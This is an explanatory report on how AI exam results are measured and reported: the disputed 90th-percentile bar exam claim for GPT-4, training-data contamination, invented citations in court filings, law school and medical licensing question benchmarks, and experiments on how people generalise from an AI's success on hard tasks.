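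A percentile among those who passed is a weak comparison because bar candidates gain nothing by scoring 330 instead of 280, so their scores may understate what they could do. Martínez explained this to the New York State Bar Association by comparing the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, where a recruit who can already run that fast has little reason to train for a faster time (Alexander, 2024, *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*).

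### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile despite the criticism. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they considered it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back.

The first reason supports the score of 297, but the dispute is over which test-takers to compare it with. The second reason does affect the comparison, since weaker students would push GPT-4's percentile up. But Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, so the same adjustment would raise both the July and February figures and leave most of the gap between them.

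The ability of test-takers changes over time, so a percentile should be reported with its date as well as its comparison group. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the national average on the multiple-choice part was 140.7 in July 2026, down from 142.4 a year earlier. Such shifts are small compared with the difference of about 18 points between the February and July medians in Illinois.

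Katz and Bommarito also promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Its abstract mentions no percentile. It makes the claim their evidence supports best, that GPT-4 scored about 297 points, well above the pass mark in every UBE jurisdiction.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Soon after the release, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that they suspected OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data. They also argued that, even if it hadn't, professional exams are a poor way to compare software with people.

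Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of contamination came from programming problems. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021, and none of ten recent ones. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. They tested problems from around that date and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September, but none published after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it supplied a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

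They also treated sensitivity to a question's wording as a sign of memorisation. The researcher Melanie Mitchell had changed some details of a business school question in ways that would not fool a person, and ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, got it wrong. But a reader who tried the same question on GPT-4 replied that it had answered correctly every time.

The Codeforces results are strong evidence that GPT-4 memorised some programming problems, but weak evidence about the bar exam. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor called the bar exam the only exception to OpenAI's use of public tests. They inferred from the involvement of outside collaborators that someone had prepared a fresh exam. They were half right, because the essays and practical tasks dated from July 2022, after most of the training data, but the multiple-choice questions came from older exams and were on sale.

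*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, assumes that GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar exam questions and finds no record of a check. OpenAI did check, and its appendix gives the overlap for the bar exam as 0%. But OpenAI used a crude method, searching the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, this would miss a question republished with different names and numbers.

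OpenAI's results on other exams suggest that having exact copies of questions in the training data didn't help GPT-4 much. OpenAI found 39% of the LSAT questions there, but GPT-4 did better on the rest, and counting only those would have raised its score from 163 to 169. Close paraphrases of the multiple-choice questions could still have inflated the bar score a little. The essay scores are less likely to have been inflated this way, but the essays were also the part with the weakest marking.

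### Bar questions and lawyers' work

Narayanan and Kapoor considered their second objection the deeper one. Like Roschelle, they argued that a model can answer with shallower reasoning than a person would need, because it has seen so many similar questions. They also wrote that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Bar exams overemphasise knowledge of the subject, which language models are best at, and underemphasise practical skills.

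They offered no test results to support this objection, and the exam's practical tasks partly answer it. In each task, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal materials from an invented state, and must write something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo. They must rely on the supplied materials, even where these contradict real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do poorly on these tasks and were surprised by how well it did. In a dispute over a marriage, it correctly identified which state's law applied and concluded that a court could annul the marriage but had no power over property in another state.

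That is evidence of a skill lawyers use, not just of recall. But these tasks count for only a fifth of the total score, the sample included only two of them, and the authors graded the answers themselves. Someone had also already gathered every relevant document and stated the question clearly, which is much of a lawyer's job in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI tools in their own work instead. This is good advice for anyone deciding whether to use one. They also called it "far-fetched" that ChatGPT could replace professionals, but the exam's weaknesses don't support that claim. If a test is a poor measure of how well a model does legal work, a high score on it can't show that the model does the work badly.

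### What the headlines left out

OpenAI's sentence contained two qualifications, that the exam was simulated and that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real situations. Even in the legal press, headlines such as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* omitted both. The article said that GPT-4 had taken all sections of the July 2022 exam, although only the written questions came from that exam. Forbes wrote that GPT-4 "Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", wrongly describing the test-takers as lawyers.

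These reports exaggerated the exam result. Others used it to draw conclusions about legal work, following the lead of people behind the experiment. Illinois Tech, Katz's own university, said in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), that the result proved AI could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". Pablo Arredondo, Casetext's co-founder and one of the paper's authors, told LawNext (2023) that the model's ability to interpret text heralded "a new age in the practice of law". A score of 297 doesn't establish either claim. Journalists who repeated these claims were quoting experts, so careless reporting doesn't fully explain the loss of OpenAI's caveats.

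Above the Law drew a different lesson, suggesting in its headline that the result might "Finally Kill The Bar Exam". This is reasonable, because if software can pass an exam without being able to do the job, the exam may be testing the wrong things in people too, as critics in Nevada had concluded on other grounds.

When Martínez's paper appeared in a journal in 2024, the coverage became more negative. Live Science's headline, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, added that the model "didn't even break the 70th percentile". But Martínez had confirmed the multiple-choice score and accepted that GPT-4 passed. A reader who followed only the headlines would have gone from overrating GPT-4 to underrating it, though its score had not changed. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Martínez had replicated a multiple-choice score of 297, which is impossible on a section marked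 out of 200.

The New York State Bar Association responded by offering lawyers a 90-minute course on what the result meant. Martínez argued there that language models were struggling with the tasks closest to a lawyer's daily work, citing GPT-4's weaker performance on the essays. His argument relies heavily on the essay marks he had criticised. His practical advice, which Alexander also reports, was sounder. He said AI can speed up legal research, as long as lawyers check that the cases it cites exist.

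### Invented citations in court

By then lawyers had good reason to check. The first widely reported case of invented citations involved Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca in New York. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June the judge, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Mata's lawyers filed the brief two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so its bar exam result did not cause them to trust ChatGPT too much, though people often tell the story as a sequel to that result. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which Katz and colleagues scored at 213, a clear fail.

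Many others have since done the same. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, and by the end of 2025 it listed more than 500. It includes only cases that courts noticed, and many of them involve people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period, so the count doesn't give an error rate. The database also doesn't show how many of the people who filed invented material had heard that AI could pass the bar.

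It does show a risk that the bar exam was not designed to measure. The essays ask candidates to state legal rules and apply them, and the practical tasks supply the cases, so a candidate can score 297 without having to find a real precedent. This hardly matters for human graduates, because few people who know the law would invent a case and submit it to a judge. Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might "hallucinate sources" and recommended keeping a person involved in any use of it.

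In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee adopted a similar rule, advising that how thoroughly a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. Under this guidance, a lawyer can't rely on a tool because of its exam score alone.

### Law school exams at Maryland

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the legal research company Descrybe has since announced a perfect bar score, which a later section examines. Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have tracked the progress of newer models by giving them the same final exams as their students and grading the answers on the same curve. This fixes two faults of the bar exam study, because the graders routinely mark these exams and the reference group is known.

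An older model, GPT-4-turbo, had received grades between B+ and D. In spring 2025 the professors tested o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. The professors could explain two of the lower grades. They had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the instructions for one exam. On the administrative law exam, o3 had no information that the Supreme Court had overruled Chevron, a leading precedent on how far courts should defer to government agencies.

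Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted mistakes like the second one, writing that a model has little to draw on when a court has just changed the law. A client could lose a case because of advice based on an overruled precedent. Giving the model access to recent decisions would easily prevent this, and the professors planned to do so next time. They also planned to make the grading truly blind, so the 2025 graders may have known which answers were o3's.

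A year later the professors tested GPT-5.5. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* reports two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not done noticeably better than o3, and had arguably done worse, and that progress might have levelled off. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* gave the answer "Maybe not".

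The grades are weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-5.5 had fewer A+s than o3 but also fewer Bs, and it looks worse mainly if one ignores o3's two lowest grades. The professors acknowledge that with eight exams, the difference could be noise. An A+ is also the highest grade available, so a model that already earns several has little room to show improvement. This limit also weakens their remark that GPT-5.5 was "far short of superhuman," because the grades can't show performance above the best student's.

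A Stanford study from 2026 avoided this ceiling by comparing answers directly. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then judged pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a language model. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that the AI answers won three-quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as potentially misleading or harmful.

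This study is much better evidence of skill in explaining law than GPT-4's essay marks were, because the judging was blind and the human answers came from experts. It directly supports using such models to tutor law students, which it was designed to test. It is weaker evidence about advising clients, who seldom ask such clear questions.

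## Experiments on how people generalise from an AI's success at a hard task

Someone who hears that GPT-4 passed the bar exam may conclude that it can also do simpler legal work, such as noticing that two letters in a file concern different clients. This would be a safe conclusion about a law graduate. Several experiments since 2023 have examined whether people reason about AI systems in the same way, and how much doing so misleads them.

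### One ability and a borrowed order of difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) breaks the inference into two assumptions. One is that a performer has a single level of ability within a field, such as mathematics, and that tasks in the field can be ranked from easy to hard. The chance of success then rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use such models, from item response theory, to estimate pupils' proficiency. Under these models, success at a hard task is better evidence of high ability than success at an easy one, because weak performers seldom manage it, and failure at an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one.

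The other assumption is that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI. Most users have a fair idea of what other people find difficult and very little idea of where a particular AI system will go wrong, so they borrow the human ranking. This is projection of human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe it with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (true difficulty for the AI)

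A person with a λ of 1 judges the AI entirely by human standards, while a person with a λ of 0 knows which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is an error, since the human ranking of difficulty may be a good guide for a user with little information. It misleads people only where it differs from the AI's ranking.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much that can matter. The simplest formula from item response theory is

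*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where *P* is the chance of success, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Suppose an observer thinks that a test-taker's ability is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. A hard bar exam question has a difficulty of 2, and noticing that the letters concern different clients has a difficulty of −1. A test-taker with an ability of 3 would get the bar question right 73% of the time, and one with an ability of 0 only 12% of the time. If the test-taker gets it right, the chance that the ability is 3 rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

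A test-taker with an ability of 3 would succeed with the letters 98% of the time, and one with an ability of 0 would succeed 73% of the time. Weighting these by 86% and 14%, the observer now predicts a 95% chance of success.

For a language model, unlike a human test-taker, bar questions might be easier than muddled files, perhaps because its training text contained thousands of similar questions and few such files.

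| | With human difficulties | With the model's own difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the bar question | 2 | −1 |
| Difficulty of the letters | −1 | 2 |
| Chance that ability is 3, after a right answer | 86% | 57% |
| Predicted success with the letters | 95% | 47% |

An observer who assumes that tasks are as hard for the model as they are for humans reads too much into the right answer and also expects the letters to be easy. A longer exam would correct only the first mistake. Even if hundreds of answers established that the model's ability was 3, the observer would predict 98% success with the letters, while the true rate would be 73%. The formula uses the same ability in both columns, so the whole error comes from the observer's assumed order of difficulty.

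### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school maths

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks for which how hard humans found them did little to predict an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test for schools, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, against 67% for the adults, but it got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult could do.

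They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's chance of success on ten questions each, and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Neither group heard about the other kind of test-taker, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, while predictions for a person fell from about 85% to about 30%. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

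The slope for ChatGPT was about half as steep as the slope for people. This could mean that participants only partly assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, or that they thought ChatGPT was better at maths and so less likely to struggle. The second explanation accounts for at least some of the gap, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people produced nearly the same slope as those predicting ChatGPT.

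Another part of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT had answered a very hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and then predicted again. A right answer raised their predictions more when that different question was hard. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a right answer to a question that 87% of adults failed raised predictions about 13 percentage points more than a right answer to one that 7% failed. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered predictions about five points more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

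This is close to the inference from the bar exam, except that participants always had to predict how ChatGPT would do on a hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard questions because people were already so confident about ChatGPT on easy ones that a success could hardly raise their predictions. The experiment therefore did not test whether success on a hard task raises expectations for an easy one. The researchers also acknowledge another possible explanation for their results: because two hard questions resemble each other, participants may partly have been generalising from one task to a similar one without thinking about ability at all.

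### Deciding which work to hand over

Projection should also affect what people use an AI for. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a firm that projects fully would never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task. Once it saw the AI beat people at the hard kind, it would conclude that the AI had more ability and give it the easy kind too.

In the experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 maths problems one at a time to a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the high-school problems. For half the participants, the researchers called the AI "Morgan" and gave it a human-like logo and an animated typing effect. For the other half, they called it a black box and avoided comparing it to a human. In a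 final decision about ten more problems of each kind, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

A human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to treat the AI as good at everything or nothing. But the mathematical result holds only for full projection, and most of the Morgan group still found the best policy after 60 rounds of feedback. The mistake was also small, since giving the AI all 20 problems would produce about 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using only people.

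The evidence that the black-box presentation improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduced full adoption. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again.

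### Parents and a chatbot's strange mistakes

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website that gives research-based advice to parents. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have already checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each of 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones.

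Only the useless answers differed between the groups. One group saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, and the other saw odder ones. For example, if a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat would be a more understandable mistake than one about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless.

The odd mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable mistakes did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen odd mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the true difference in use could easily be much smaller or larger.

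This experiment is good evidence that people judge an AI's errors by how human they seem. It is only indirect evidence about what people conclude when an AI passes an exam, because everyone saw the same successes. It suggests that the danger is people trusting an AI too little, since most of Dewey's answers were useful but two strange ones turned parents away.

### The human generalisation function

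A maths test covers one field, but people use language models for almost anything. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how beliefs about a model carry over between very different questions. It defines the human generalisation function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, after seeing how it answered another. This is written *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), where *f* is the model, *x*′ is the question the person has seen it answer, and *x* is the new question.

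"Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?" (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and then estimated again. The study collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench. The tasks ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

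For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the other. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom, for instance, didn't affect whether they thought it could do arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, so their collection exaggerates how often people generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the finding compatible with their own model, since people may think that maths and physics draw on nearly the same ability, and that maths and literature draw on different ones. On this view, a bar exam result would raise expectations about legal work more than about medicine.

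Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their beliefs. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One wrong answer may therefore be more likely than one right answer to change a reader's view of a system.

Some of their examples closely resemble the inference from the bar exam. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity from figures for income and spending, and people who saw this became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's view of morality, but failed to say which of two short scenarios described an obvious wrong. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such expectations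 fail.

### Beliefs about people and beliefs about models

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison between people and language models as test-takers, using high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. When the test-taker was a person, respondents who were confident that the next answer would be correct were usually right, and their accuracy rose with their confidence. Their confidence was a less reliable guide when the test-taker was a language model.

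Respondents didn't know whether a person or a machine had answered, so they can't have applied different rules to each. The same habits of inference worked better for people, which supports the idea that these habits come from experience with people. However, the comparison used only two kinds of question, 585 pairs of questions, and human answers from 15 people.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared beliefs about people and AI more directly. In January 2023, 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners in each topic, so any large difference in the estimates had to come from the participants' beliefs.

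A third of the participants never learned any real scores. On average, they guessed that another person had scored 0.8 points higher than they had and that the AI had scored 3.0 points higher. The others saw the real scores after every set, but by the end they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally strong human one.

Kelly and colleagues used item response models to infer what participants believed about their partners' abilities. For both kinds of partner, a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than a model with a single ability, so people do not literally assume that an AI has one level of ability. But they expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely related than another person's, even though the real relationships were similar for both. When a weak AI did badly in the first round, participants lowered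 their estimates for all four topics, including two in which they were already underestimating it.

One result fits less well with projection. Among participants who received no scores, those who thought they had done badly on a set expected less of a human partner but hardly lowered their estimate for the AI. People seem to rely less on their own experience of difficulty when judging an AI than when judging another person, which is consistent with the flatter slope for ChatGPT.

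### Larger models when mistakes are costly

The best-known finding of Vafa and colleagues is that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. They illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second succeed at advanced calculus gives it all three kinds of problem and gets wrong answers to all the basic calculus ones. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but its error rate in use is higher.

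To look for this in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, the score for one question is

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

A belief scores higher for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones, and *α* sets the weight given to the wrong ones. *α* is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and 99 for a user who requires 99% confidence, as a person might for medical advice.

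When *α* was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569 out of 1, and a small model called Alpaca had the lowest, 0.466. When *α* was 99, the order reversed, with Alpaca scoring 0.392 and GPT-4 coming last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The gap in the high-stakes case is only 0.013, and the researchers didn't survey people about each model but used BERT to estimate their beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also rescaled each model's scores to a possible range of 0 to 1, which removes most of the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. With an *α* of 99, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. This suggests that people would be slightly worse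 at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes, but it doesn't show that someone who relied on GPT-4 would get more wrong answers than someone who relied on Alpaca.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No exact replication of these experiments seems to have appeared. The closest study is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

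More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the complexity of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. People bid 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger difference, based on Dreyfuss and Raux's work. They did find that failures on simple diagrams lowered people's opinion of AI's general usefulness more, but this was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.036).

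The experiment suggests that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors as long as it is clear. People know that a calculator can't hold a conversation, for example, and still use it for sums. The pattern in this experiment was easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and a summary followed. An exam result, by contrast, doesn't identify the simple tasks on which the system fails. The study also varied the system's failures, so it doesn't show how people respond when a system succeeds at a hard task.

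*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which concerns time and effort more than accuracy, reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, such as writing a short thank-you note.

### Whether the assumptions suit newer models

The AI systems in the main experiments are old. Models in 2026 solve far harder mathematics than anything in a school test, so a person who assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for a model would make few mistakes about school maths. If newer models are reliable on nearly everything that is easy for people, anyone who concludes from a model's success at a hard task that it can do easier ones will usually be right, whatever their reasoning.

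The assumption of a single ability has some support. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five of the tests. A model that scores higher than others on one test therefore tends to score higher on the rest. But this compares models with one another, so it doesn't establish that what is easy for people is also easy for any of the models. As in the worked example, a single ability can explain the scores even if the order of difficulty differs from the one people are used to.

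A model's success at one task may not carry over to another, even within the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on predicting different facts from the same datasets. Their accuracy varied so much from one fact to another that the paper advises checking a model on each prediction task separately.

The evidence is also mixed on whether tasks that are harder for people are harder for models. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and they did better on those that human experts had judged easier to predict, so the human ranking would have helped predict the models' performance. But a system can also be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, which researchers call jagged intelligence. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sum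 about picking kiwis that includes the irrelevant detail that five of them were rather small. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when such details were added. The next section covers how closely human and model difficulty agree on medical exam questions.

### From single answers to exam headlines

None of these experiments showed participants a headline about a licensing exam, and no published study appears to have done so. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that news of GPT-4 passing the bar leads readers to expect a system as generally capable as a person, but offers no data on what readers concluded.

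A headline about an exam score may raise readers' expectations more than a single marked answer to a maths question does, because it reports success on hundreds of questions and names an exam that people associate with years of training. But readers may also discount a company's claims about its own product, and people who use chatbots every day have already seen them make mistakes. A later section covers experiments in which patients and doctors were told how accurate an AI was.

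Researchers could test the effect of exam headlines directly and at low cost. They could show a true headline about a model's bar exam result to half of the participants, ask all of them how likely the model is to succeed at each of several simple legal tasks, and then run the model on those tasks. The difference between the two groups' estimates would measure the headline's effect, and comparing the estimates with the model's results would show whether the headline made them more or less accurate.

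## What a near-perfect score on medical licensing questions measures

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three steps of the American medical licensing exam. The best models now answer about 95% of similar questions correctly. A score that high leaves little room for improvement, so researchers have started altering the questions and comparing which ones models and people get wrong.

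### From the pass mark to "expert level"

Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on sample questions from the official USMLE website, released in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. Two physicians marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. ChatGPT got 56% of Step 1, 59% of Step 2 and 61% of Step 3 right in the format that candidates see, against a pass mark of about 60%. These percentages exclude indeterminate answers. Counting those as wrong, since a candidate would get no credit for them, lowers the scores to 36%, 57% and 56%.

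The 36% may understate ChatGPT's performance on Step 1. Kung and colleagues say they removed questions with images, which ChatGPT could not view, leaving 119 for Step 1. But *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance* (Elkin, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full Step 1 sample had 119 questions, 29 of them with images or other visual material. If those 29 stayed in and ChatGPT got none of them right, it scored 48% on the rest. Even so, "near" is generous for Step 1, though fair for Steps 2 and 3.

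Google adapted its language model PaLM to medicine to create Med-PaLM. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* credits the adaptation with greatly reducing PaLM's scientific errors and harmful answers. Google named "expert-level medical question answering" as the goal in the title of its 2023 paper on the next version, Med-PaLM 2.

"Expert-level" usually means only that a model's percentage on a fixed set of questions matches or beats a figure for human experts on the same set. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) use the term this way in *From Small to Large*. In September 2026 they tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, got 94.7% on MedQA, the set that developers cite most often. Even the weakest model got 67.5%, well above the 60% that Kung and colleagues had treated as a pass.

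### How MedQA differs from the USMLE

MedQA is a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Its English test set has 1,273 items, each with a short patient vignette, a question about diagnosis or management, and four possible answers. People often report a MedQA score as if it were a USMLE score. Nananukul and Kejriwal, for example, call MedQA "the licensing examination" in their summary.

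The USMLE consists of three exams, each with its own pass mark. Candidates usually take Step 1, which is mainly on basic science, after two years of study, and Step 2, on clinical reasoning and management, after another year and a half on the wards. They take Step 3 after at least six months of postgraduate training. A MedQA percentage is an average over one pool of questions, so it can't establish that a model would pass all three exams.

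Kung and colleagues point out other differences between MedQA and the official 2022 sample. MedQA's questions became public between 2009 and 2020, so later models have probably trained on many of them, and some of the questions test outdated medical ideas. The official sample also has five options per question instead of four, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to 20%.

Contamination seems to explain less of today's scores than one might fear. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen some of them before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. The test is indirect, since a knowledgeable reader can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, and a model may have trained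 on a question without being able to reproduce it.

All 14 models scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by between 5.5 and 16.2 points. MedBullets is a set of exam-preparation questions that have appeared online since April 2022. Either these newer questions are harder or the older ones are more familiar to the models, and the scores alone don't show which.

Early tests also left out questions that a text-only model couldn't read. Elkin and colleagues removed 24% of the Step 1 sample questions, 12% of Step 2 and 8% of Step 3 because they had a visual component, such as a photograph, graph or scan. They dropped a few more for other reasons, including two that used a two-page drug advertisement. A model that got every remaining Step 1 question right and every removed one wrong would still score 73% on the full sample. The omissions therefore matter little to a claim that a strong model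 passed, but they matter a great deal to a claim that it was nearly perfect.

### Four Spanish exams and 839 questions

The most detailed comparison of models with human candidates is *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026), which used Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. These exams rank graduates for training places instead of licensing them. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* reports that about 13,700 people took part in the medical competition a year earlier, for some 9,000 places. An exam that ranks people needs questions that many of them will get wrong, and the average candidate in medicine got 65% right.

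García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave the 839 valid questions to 12 configurations of language models. Six used GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and six used three sizes of Claude 4.5. Half were told to answer as an expert, and the other half were given a neutral instruction. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, got 795 questions right (94.8%), including 202 of the 203 in medicine. All 12 gave the right answer to 668 of the 828 questions with complete data.

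The researchers then asked whether the questions that were hard for people were also hard for the models. They ranked the questions by the share of candidates who got each one right, ranked them again by the share of the 12 configurations that did, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

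A low correlation proves little on its own when scores are this high. The 668 questions that every configuration answered correctly tie for easiest, so the models' ranking can't reproduce the candidates' order among them. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the correlation they would expect if the models were simply much better candidates. They calculated a single difficulty for each question from the candidates' results, and gave the simulated models the same advantage over the candidates on every question, just large enough to reproduce the real models' average of 93%. They then used the item response formula from the previous section to calculate the chance of a right answer.

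Across 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of results between 0.59 and 0.66 and none as low as 0.40. The ceiling therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between 1 and 0.40. The simulation also predicted that every configuration would get about 51 questions right that fewer than half of the candidates would, but the real exams had 147 such questions.

A model's score is harder to interpret than a person's. If a person scores 70%, a reader can guess fairly well which questions they missed, because people tend to find the same questions hard. The same guess about a model would be less reliable. The models' advantage over people was evidently much larger on some questions than on others, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that a model is ahead by the same amount on every question.

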